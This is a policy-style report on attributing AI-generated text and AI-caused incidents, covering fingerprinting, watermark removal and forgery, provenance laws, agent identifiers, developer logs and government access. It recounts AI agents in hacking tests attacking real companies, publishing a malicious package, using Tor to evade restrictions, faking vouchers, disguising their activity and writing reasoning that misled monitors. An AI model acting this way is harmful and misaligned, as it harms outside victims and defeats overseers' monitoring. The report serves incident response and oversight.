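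The result holds for groups of models and shouldn't be used to judge a single one. In VAIL's data, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 closest, while a model built on NVIDIA's own models had 38 Qwen models among its closest 100. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain some of the resemblance.

A model's country label can be misleading. An "American" model may contain parameters from a Chinese model, along with any flaws in them, and a "Chinese" model running on a server in Ohio may send no data to China. Chang and colleagues still consider the publisher's country relevant to jurisdiction and accountability. But during an incident, investigators can't tell from the label who was operating the model or who can shut it down. If a government learned that an attacker had used DeepSeek, that alone would not be a reason to blame China.

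### Resellers and mixed models

An attacker can also hide by using an unmodified hosted model through a reseller, which buys access and passes on its customers' requests. The developer then sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared.

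Some resellers probably do not supply the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues updated LLMmap, the eight-question test, and used it to check 24 model offerings from three resellers. Eleven (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" answered most like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. On six services the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches would be a false alarm. Still, Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and they could not tell whether a reseller changed models later.

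If a reseller has substituted another model, the developer named in the attacker's settings may find no matching requests. The reseller may be the only one who knows where the requests went, and investigators may not know who the reseller is.

When an attacker switches models during an operation, a method that assumes a single author can attribute every message to one model with high confidence and miss the other. Suppose the attacker uses model A for 60 messages and model B for 40, and each message favours the model that wrote it by three to one. The combined evidence would favour A as the sole author by 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, to one. Testing each session or account separately would help, provided the attacker did not switch models within a session.

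### How much accuracy rewriting removes

Attackers can have another model rewrite their text, and many people do the same for innocent reasons. Two studies from October 2026 measured the effect of this rewriting. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used summaries of financial risks written by seven models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used answers from eight model families to varied questions.

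| Study | Text | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (guessing: 14%) | Original | 98.7% |
| | Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| | Paraphrased by a model from another family | 53.1% |
| | Rewritten in the style of human-written company filings | 29.0% |
| Modarres and colleagues (guessing: 12.5%) | Original | 81.4% |
| | Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| | Paraphrased, then stripped of opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% |

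The losses differ so much that no single figure for "accuracy after paraphrasing" would be reliable. Accuracy also depends on the amount of text. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, Modarres and colleagues' accuracy was 22% to 27%. Even with unaltered text, it was only 36% when the models had been asked to rewrite something, since rewriting leaves less room for a model's own habits. A phishing email adapted from a bank's genuine letter may be similarly hard to trace.

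The classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning either. Armstrong let a classifier withhold judgment when several answers were plausible. It usually did so with paraphrased text, giving a single wrong answer in only 0.3% of cases. After the change of style, it gave a single wrong answer in 41% of cases, and in 86% for the worst-affected model.

Investigators can recover much of the lost accuracy if they know how the attacker rewrites text. When Armstrong trained a classifier on the same kinds of rewriting, its accuracy rose above 99%. It averaged 95.7% on kinds of rewriting left out of its training, though all of them were fairly similar.

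Rewriting also affected model identification far more than detection of AI use. Armstrong's test for distinguishing AI-written from human-written text stayed almost perfect after every rewrite. That test was easier than a real case because the human texts were extracts from company filings, while the AI texts were summaries.

Rewriting also seems to interfere less with linking messages to one another than with identifying the model that wrote them. White and colleagues found that their method for recognising the same agent in two conversations remained useful even when another model paraphrased every reply.

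### False trails

A distilled model can mislead investigators even if nobody intends it to. Ko and colleagues tested their text-based method on several distilled models, and it identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had started from different base models. This is useful to a company that suspects a rival of copying, but in an incident, investigators could trace the student's writing to the teacher's developer, who wasn't involved. Modarres and colleagues could tell students from their teachers 75% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the pair, but they needed samples from both, so an investigator whose reference set contains only the teacher can't make that comparison.

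Someone can also deliberately make one model's text look like another's. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote summaries from one model so that classifiers would attribute them to a specific other model. The models were Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT, and the classifiers were 85.9% accurate on the original summaries. Against classifiers that the researchers had not used while developing the rewriter, the forgeries succeeded 60.8% of the time across four kinds of text and 70.2% of the time on news.

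These figures imply that a match is poor evidence against forgery. If a classifier attributes a genuine GPT text to GPT about 86% of the time and a forged one about 61% of the time, a genuine text is only 1.4 times as likely as a forged one to produce a match. Investigators have to judge from other evidence whether anybody had a reason to imitate GPT. The study covered only summaries, and nobody has shown how often real attackers attempt such forgeries, but a state that wanted to blame a rival's AI company would have a reason to try.

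### Are fingerprints too fragile to use against attackers?

Designers of fingerprinting methods usually test them against ordinary changes rather than deliberate attacks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. Those schemes help developers prove that they own a model somebody else is hosting, which is a different task from tracing an anonymous email, but the results on rewritten text show the same weakness. The attackers whom governments most want to identify are also the most likely to disguise their output, so average accuracy may overstate how well fingerprints work in the cases that matter most.

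Defenders of fingerprinting can argue that a fingerprint only has to narrow the list of candidates until better records confirm one. In Modarres and colleagues' test, an investigator who contacted the developer of the top-ranked family would have reached the right company about seven times in ten, even after a full paraphrase. Many attackers also make no effort to hide, as the open control servers show. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same narrowing to lineage, naming a set of possible ancestors instead of a single one. Its tests used 455 fairly small models with up to three steps of ancestry.

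A classifier's guess about which model was used is a useful lead when somebody can check it and a wrong guess wastes little time. Asking the wrong developer to search its logs might take a few hours, and the investigator can ask the developer of the second candidate at the same time. The guess is much less useful when officials treat the top candidate as a finding, or drop the others because the classifier seems confident. Investigators also need records to check the guess against. If the attacker ran a modified open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has logs of the attack, and investigators may be unable to confirm any candidate until they have the computer.

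## Do marks and identifiers added in advance help?

A developer can make its systems much easier to identify by adding a mark before anything goes wrong. Unlike a fingerprint, which relies on patterns a model happens to have, a mark is deliberate, so investigators can calculate how often it would appear by chance. Marks work well when the people running the system cooperate, but they help much less against an attacker who picks an unmarked system or removes the mark.

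| Mark | Who inserts it | Who can read it | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in text or media | Usually the company running the model | Anyone with the secret key or access to a detector | The provider, and sometimes the version or account |
| Signed provenance record | The program that makes or edits a file | Anyone with free software | The product, and often its version |
| Secret response | The model's owner, by training | Someone who knows the secret and can question the model | The model family or a particular release |
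| Agent identifier | The agent's operator or host | The system that the agent contacts | The deployment, and sometimes the account |

None of these marks identifies the human operator directly. For that, investigators usually need the provider's account records.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known method for text:

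1. Before the model picks each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the score of every green token. When several tokens would fit, the model now picks a green one more often than it otherwise would.
3. It makes a new split for the next token, so no word is always green and readers notice nothing odd.

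Someone with the key can test a suspicious text by recreating the splits and counting the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt.

In unmarked text, about half the tokens should be green by luck. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 130 are green. The expected number is 100, and the typical random variation (the standard deviation) is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The test score is the gap divided by that variation:

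z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would reach 130 green tokens only about once in 75,000 tries. If 50 providers each used their own key, the chance of a false match with any of the 49 that didn't generate the text would be about 1 in 1,500. This is much lower than in the earlier fingerprinting example, where the test produced about one false match among 50 candidates.

The calculation assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so a well-designed detector counts each pair only once.

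### Short, edited and technical text

The score depends on the length of the text and how much of the signal remains. The table assumes that 65% of the tokens in the original text are green, as in the example. The last column shows the score if editing has destroyed the signal in half of the tokens.

| Length | Score for the original | Score after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.1 | 1.1 |
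| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 tokens | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If edits remove half the signal, investigators need four times as much text for the same confidence. An edited 200-token email would have about 115 green tokens, and roughly one unmarked email in 50 would have at least that many. Changing a word can also spoil the evidence from the next word, since each split depends on the word before it.

The method also works only when the model has a choice of words. Suppose a 200-token script has only 40 tokens where the model could reasonably have written something else. If 65% of those are green and the rest follow chance, about 106 tokens are green in total and the score is 0.8. Watermarks therefore work poorly for much of the evidence in cyber intrusions, where commands have to follow an exact form.

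Paraphrasing by another model is a more serious threat than light editing. *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023) proposes retrieval as a defense. Retrieval is a form of logging in which the provider saves its outputs and searches them for a text with a similar meaning.

Another approach is to mark whole sentences. The software generates candidate sentences until the meaning of one falls in a permitted region, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should stay in that region. *AliMark* (2026) is one attempt to make such marks survive paraphrasing. But an email has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the evidence is much weaker than in the 200-token example. If half of all possible meanings are permitted, ten unmarked sentences would all pass by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

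### Reading and forging watermarks

A basic watermark shows only that a text probably came from a system with a particular key. A provider can use a more elaborate one to encode an identifier, such as a version or account number. Telling a million accounts apart takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. Even at 50 tokens per bit, the text would need 1,000 tokens, and most phishing emails are shorter.

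*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) examines whether everyone could be given access to a watermark detector. If only the provider can read the mark, a responder has to guess which provider to ask and then wait for an answer, but if everyone can use the detector, an attacker can keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. A reasonable compromise would be to give trusted responders access and limit how many tests anyone else can run.

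Attackers can also forge watermarks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that someone who queries a watermarked model enough can learn to remove its watermark or add it to other text. Their attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. A z-score of 4.2 doesn't protect against forgery, because it only shows that the watermark pattern is unlikely to have appeared by chance.

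An attacker could also frame a provider without forging a watermark, by taking a genuine watermarked reply about medicines and changing one dose to a lethal one. Most of the watermark would survive, so the provider would appear to have written the dangerous line. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) addresses this by using complementary watermarks to identify where a text came from and detect whether it was changed. Courts may still hesitate to rely on watermarks, because Mikros's doubts about AI detectors as evidence also apply to them.

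### Signed records attached to files

A provenance record is attached to a file and describes its origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that creates an image calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the program's name, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature.

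A valid signature is strong evidence of which product made a file, as long as nobody has stolen the key, but it is very easy to lose. ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe’s Article 50* (2026) explains that software that supports the standard can add a new signed record for each edit, while other software may strip the record or fail to update it. Messaging apps and social networks often remove it when they compress an upload. The standard's remedy is to add an invisible watermark, which can help someone find the lost record.

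Responders should save the original file, because a screenshot or forwarded copy may have lost its identifying record. Lawyers can destroy that record even when they are careful, because the software they use to convert and stamp documents for court alters the files.

Use of marks was uneven when the new marking laws began to apply in August 2026. ComplexDiscovery cites a press report that OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI had all adopted either C2PA records or SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. The same report found neither mark in images from Midjourney, a popular image generator, and two specialist publications had also found none. A fraudster could therefore have used Midjourney to make unmarked pictures.

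Signed records don't help trace a cloned voice on a phone call, because the victim receives only sound, with no file to carry the record. A watermark in the sound might survive the phone line and be detectable in a recording of the call.

### What the EU and California require

Both jurisdictions now have marking laws, and they began to apply on the same day.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
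|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with major changes on 30 September |
| Covers | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Required content of the mark | That AI generated or manipulated the material | Provider, system and version, date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the material |
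| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

The later date for older systems comes from a change to the EU's timetable, which the guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises. Both laws require marking only as far as it is technically feasible.

In June, the European Commission also announced a voluntary code on how to comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally calls for several layers of marking because no single technique is good enough. Providers who sign up should use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and may add fingerprinting or logging, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology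 that meets the criteria for the metadata.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) removes that threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file. They may restrict access to prevent misuse, and the tool generally must not reveal personal information. A responder can therefore use it to learn the product and version, but would have to ask the provider whether it can trace the unique identifier to an account.

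Neither EU nor California law guarantees that a responder can learn from a phishing email which model wrote it. The EU's duty covers text but doesn't require the mark to name a model, while California's requires the model's name and version but doesn't cover text. These differences matter more for tracing an incident than the similarities do, although the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules call them "aligned" with California's in a statement that appears in Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). In practice, a watermark may still reveal the provider, because reading it requires that provider's key.

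From 1 January 2027, California will also prohibit large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance records, and sites that offer models for download from knowingly offering systems that leave out the required marks. From 2028, new cameras and phones must mark their recordings by default, which should help people prove that a real photograph is real. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The ban is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud, but it may discourage businesses from selling watermark removal.

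### Secret responses trained into a model

A model's owner can train it to give a particular reply to a secret question. The question might be a meaningless string of 12 words, and the reply "copper umbrella Thursday". If the owner puts the question to a rival's chatbot and gets that reply, the chatbot probably runs on the owner's model or a copy of it. If ten such questions all get the expected replies, coincidence is almost impossible. An owner who gives each licensed copy its own secret questions and replies can also tell which copy leaked.

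These secrets do not mark ordinary output, so they cannot help anyone trace an email or a script. To use them, investigators need the owner's help and either a live system to query or a copy of the model to run. Bruckner points out that such marks serve the model's owner, and that an outsider checking an untrusted service can't add them.

Secret responses might help identify the model behind a fraudulent chatbot that is still talking to victims. But if the owner published the model for download, a match shows only that the chatbot's model derives from a public file, which millions of people could have. Each secret also loses much of its value once the owner reveals it, because the chatbot's operator can then block that question. The ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues bypassed were of this general type, so a missing reply is weak evidence that the model is somebody else's.

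### Identifiers carried by agents

When an AI agent acts on someone else's system, the system's owner could ask it to identify itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. The proposal is meant to help during incidents, when an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut a system down.

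An identifier in plain text is easy to fake, because any program can claim to be somebody's shopping assistant. Signed requests solve this. The agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The operator uses the secret key to sign each request, covering details such as the destination and time, and the website checks the signature with the published key. An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures defines the format. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests this way in 2025.

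A signature usually identifies the company running the agent. If the request also carries an instance identifier, the company can look up the session and account behind it. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried such identifiers, Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI on the first day and saved a week.

The agents' requests almost certainly would not have carried signatures, because they left the test environment by a route that OpenAI never intended. A request carries a signature only if something adds one. If the harness signs requests made through its browser tool, an agent that writes its own program to contact a website sends unsigned requests. If a gateway at the edge of the developer's network signs all traffic, the signatures stop once the agent works from an outside machine. An agent that can read the secret key could also sign requests that its operator never approved.

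Agent identifiers work only while an agent sends its requests through routes its operator controls. Websites could make identifiers more effective by refusing unsigned requests, but this would also block most human visitors, whose browsers do not sign requests. Refusing unsigned requests makes more sense for sensitive actions that only registered software should perform, although an intruder with a stolen access key might still get through.

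### What to make of a missing mark

A missing mark does not show that a human made something, or that a particular developer was uninvolved. A messaging app may have removed the file's provenance record, the text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or the model may never have added a mark.

Suppose half of a collection of images are AI-made and 60% of the AI-made ones still have a readable mark. An image without a mark then has a 29% chance of being AI-made:

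(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

This helps sort ordinary people's pictures. But if a fraudster deliberately chose an unmarked generator, investigators learn nothing from the missing mark, and the chance stays at 50%.

Open-weight models make such a choice easy. A user who runs the model can delete the watermarking step if separate software adds the mark, or try to weaken the mark with further training if the developer trained it into the parameters. The Taiwanese operator with the "abliterated" models would have needed little extra work to switch off a watermark. California's coming rule for download sites may reduce the number of unmarked models on offer, but it can't affect copies that people already have. The law also requires a mark that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove" but limits the whole duty to what is technically feasible. It is unclear what that requires of a developer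 whose users control the model.

The best argument for marks is that they let responders deal quickly with the systems that cooperate. If a city received 400 photographs of flood damage supporting insurance claims, and 300 carried the mark of one image service, investigators could send those 300 to the service the same afternoon and concentrate on the other 100. Signed requests could similarly help a company under attack separate the known agents that use its website every day from the traffic it can't explain.

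This argument is convincing as long as responders treat a mark as a lead, not as proof that the agent is behaving well. A signed agent may be following instructions that an attacker planted on a web page, or working for a criminal with a paid account. Responders can use the signature to find the right company to call, but that company still has to find out what its agent was doing.

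## What can developers and evaluators find in their own logs?

A company that runs a model can usually look up what somebody asked it to do, which commands it issued and which account it was working for. In July 2026 Anthropic used such records to find three break-ins by its own models during hacking tests. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest of these records dated from April, but nobody had searched them for attacks on real companies until late July.

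### What a log can hold

Developers' logs record prompts, outputs, tool calls, accounts and network activity. Evaluators, the organisations that test models, keep similar logs of their test runs.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the operator wanted and what the model wrote | The operator may have lied about the purpose |
| Reasoning text | The reasons the model gave for each step | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |
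| Tool calls and results | Commands the model issued and what came back | The harness reports the results and could alter them |
| Network traffic | Which machines the agent contacted, and when | The provider has it only if the agent ran on its network |
| Account and payment data | Who paid and where they connected from | The account may be stolen |
| Checkpoint identifier | The exact version of the model | It helps less if the developer has deleted that version |

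If a customer runs the harness on a laptop, the provider's log leaves out any commands the customer types by hand and the traffic between the laptop and the victim. A developer testing an agent on its own machines can record both.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for every model and component in the system. Each record should include the time, a session identifier and the name of the model. Developers could keep everything for a set period and extend that period if an incident needs investigating. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators need the agent's context, meaning everything the model could read at each step, because planted instructions may disappear once the agent has acted on them. It also recommends recording changes to an agent's memory in a form that nobody can alter.

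Companies can reduce the privacy risk of fuller logs by replacing users' names with codes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information.

### Matching a log to a victim's records

To connect a log to a harm, investigators look for something that appears both in the log and in the victim's records. They usually compare times, network addresses, credentials and files.

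Times are easy to compare, but a match is weak evidence because a large provider handles many requests at any moment. Logs may also omit them. OpenAI's transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion had no timestamps for individual actions, so outside reviewers had to work out an approximate timeline.

A network address is better evidence if the agent ran on the developer's own network, because the victim's log will contain the developer's address. A customer's attack is harder to match by address, because the provider knows where the customer's prompts came from, but the attack may have come through a different machine.

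Rare credentials and files are the best evidence, unless they have leaked publicly, as some credentials in the Hugging Face case had. A file with an unusual name or a matching hash can be as useful as a password.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how these matches can combine. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. Its transcript contains the package's name and the steps it took to open an account. PyPI should have its own record of the upload. A security company lost credentials when its scanner installed the package, and those credentials also appear in the transcript. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it gave PyPI the details needed to identify the package.

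### How complete was Anthropic's search?

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. No victim had complained, so Anthropic had no date, address or stolen file to look for. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified the victims and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment.

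All the incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Runs | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and reached a database of several hundred rows | 4 | July |
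| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 | July |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | 1 | July |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after making its own target unreachable | 1 | August |

The fourth incident reveals the most about the method. The AI agents that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, and they included an attack from January. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum that *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions, this evidence would have been gone.

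Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then read those. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

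This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it designed the second search.

### Telling real attacks from simulated ones

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that harmful runs made up fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who read only the beginning of each transcript would therefore miss most of them.

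The harmless runs also look alarming, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, 141,006 runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms alongside the six genuine cases that Anthropic found in July. Anthropic tested the filters that stop ordinary customers from using Claude for hacking and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But the filters reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before Claude had attacked anything real, so they would have blocked the harmless runs too.

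A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about half. But the monitor would probably have missed the unreleased research model's attack if that model hadn't written that it had caused harm. Since the reasoning hid one attack and exposed another, it would make sense to check transcripts both with and without it.

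Claude's stated belief that its targets were simulated also misled Anthropic's staff. In July the company gave that belief as the main explanation for the incidents, but by September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the attack separately, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the attack itself, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

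Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence there. Hints that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, but telling it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live machine stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Outsiders who can read the transcript still need access to the model to repeat this experiment, so developers have good reason to preserve the checkpoint along with the log.

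Before July, Anthropic mostly checked a sample of test transcripts after the runs had finished. Sampling works badly for events this rare, since a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that tests run by outside companies were the biggest gap. Anthropic has since added a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person.

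### How AISI and Google learned of their incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident days after OpenAI's announcement. Its agents began attacking real people and organisations on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's transcript within minutes and, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

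The agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had invented people to vouch for the change. It was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub had let the agent through, AISI might have learned of the attack much later, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an outside connection was not suspicious in itself.

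Once AISI knew there was a problem, it used automated scanning and expert readers to review all 122 runs, which involved seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had chosen the model for each run, so it could attribute every action to a model without forensic work. The difference between the models is less certain than it appears from the counts, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that this agent had left behind.

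Outsiders had also noticed the attack. The project's maintainer refused the change, and while the agent was still running, another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, according to extracts from AISI's technical report in a post by Willison (2026). They could see the code and the fake accounts, but could not tell that a government laboratory was running the agent behind them. The agent edited some of its public activity to look harmless, so AISI's transcripts are better evidence of the sequence of events than the GitHub page alone.

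Google's case took much longer to become public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during tests run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, about four months later, on the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. By then, Google had contacted the affected companies, and Irregular says it had notified the relevant labs in late July.

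These tests also show how easily a victim could match its records to one developer's log and wrongly conclude that it had explained the whole intrusion. Irregular invented a company for one exercise without realising that the name matched a real website, and models from several of its customers attacked that site. While attacking the company it had mistaken for its target, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

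### When the attacker is a customer

Developers investigating misuse by customers can search for malicious requests, but this doesn't help much in a hacking test where every prompt is a request for an attack. They can also trace one suspicious account's activity across multiple victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

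Its most detailed case concerns a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could see the group using Claude to prepare phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. No single victim could have found all of this activity in its own records.

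Anthropic is more cautious about who employed the operators. It says its attribution "is consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The evidence for Anthropic's attribution includes an operator's language, the choice of targets and the group's methods. The caution seems right, because although logs can show in great detail what an account did, Anthropic had to rely on the same kinds of clues as any other investigator of cyberattacks to connect the account to a state.

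The account may belong to another victim, like the dentist's account in the invented museum theft. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained one of their victims' AI access keys and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, and Martin points out that the company gives no overall figures on misuse. Readers therefore can't tell how much misuse Anthropic detects or misses.

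### What outsiders could check

The September report on misuse includes indicators of compromise, which are details such as malicious addresses and file hashes that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an earlier spying campaign had none. Martin also contrasts the new report with OpenAI's reports, which lack such indicators.

The malware in the Midnight Blizzard case has some independent confirmation. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, says it had identified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its findings. It had received five builds of one component in 25 days, which fits Anthropic's description of a group that kept rebuilding its tools. Only Anthropic's logs connect this work to Claude, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether an AI did the rebuilding.

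The test incidents left more public evidence. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package within about an hour, apparently without identifying Claude as its source. Anthropic has published a lightly redacted transcript of that run, and GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its terms of service. These records support the accounts of what the agents did, but identifying the models still depends on Anthropic and AISI.

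METR is to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the attack periods and lets employees share confidential information with it. This is better than a fixed set of transcripts chosen by the developer. In the OpenAI case, METR had to point out gaps in the transcripts before OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August (METR, 2026).

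Anthropic's claim to have found no further serious incidents is the hardest to check, because it concerns 481 million transcripts. An outside reviewer could test the search by hiding staged attacks among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

### Failures of logging, searching and connecting

Logging caused the fewest problems in these cases. Anthropic still had the transcript of its January incident in August, and AISI could reconstruct all 122 runs. Missing timestamps made OpenAI's reconstruction harder, but the models involved could still be identified. But these organisations were recording their own experiments, so their logs were probably much better than those of a small company using a model for customer service.

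Most of the delay came from not searching transcripts, or from searching the wrong ones. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, but it started only after another company's scandal. Its search missed a fourth incident because it left out the relevant tests. AISI's transcripts contained the attack from the start, but nobody read them until there was an alert about network traffic.

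Connecting a log to an outside harm was also difficult. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving before a comparison of credentials identified Hugging Face as their victim. Anthropic found it hard to tell from the research model's transcript alone whether anyone had suffered harm. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence, which would speed up such comparisons. But a developer still has to work out who owns the machine its model accessed and get an answer from them. Six days after finding the three break-ins, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the victims.

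## Can a government get developer logs in time?

A government that knows which company to ask can usually get logs within days or weeks, but an attack may be over in hours. The new incident-reporting laws do little to speed this up, because they require only a summary and most of their deadlines start when the developer learns that its own model was involved. Governments still get logs fastest from companies that are willing to help.

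### Routes to the evidence

The times for voluntary help, warrants and foreign requests are rough, because they depend on the company, the court and the country.

| Route | Trigger | Time | What investigators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | A request, or the developer's own discovery | Hours to weeks | Whatever the developer offers |
| Incident report | The developer discovers an event that the law covers | 24 hours to 15 days after discovery | A summary |
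| Preservation request (US) | A letter from an investigator | Starts on receipt and lasts 90 days, renewable | No data yet, but the company must keep what it has |
| Subpoena, court order or warrant (US) | An investigation, with stronger grounds for more private data | Days to weeks | Account records, or full logs with a warrant |
| Emergency disclosure (US) | Danger of death or serious injury | Hours | Logs, if the company agrees |
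| Regulator's request (EU) | A decision by the EU's AI Office | The deadline in the request | Documents and information, possibly including logs |
| Request to another country | A treaty request or a direct order | Hours to many months | Logs, if both countries' laws allow it |

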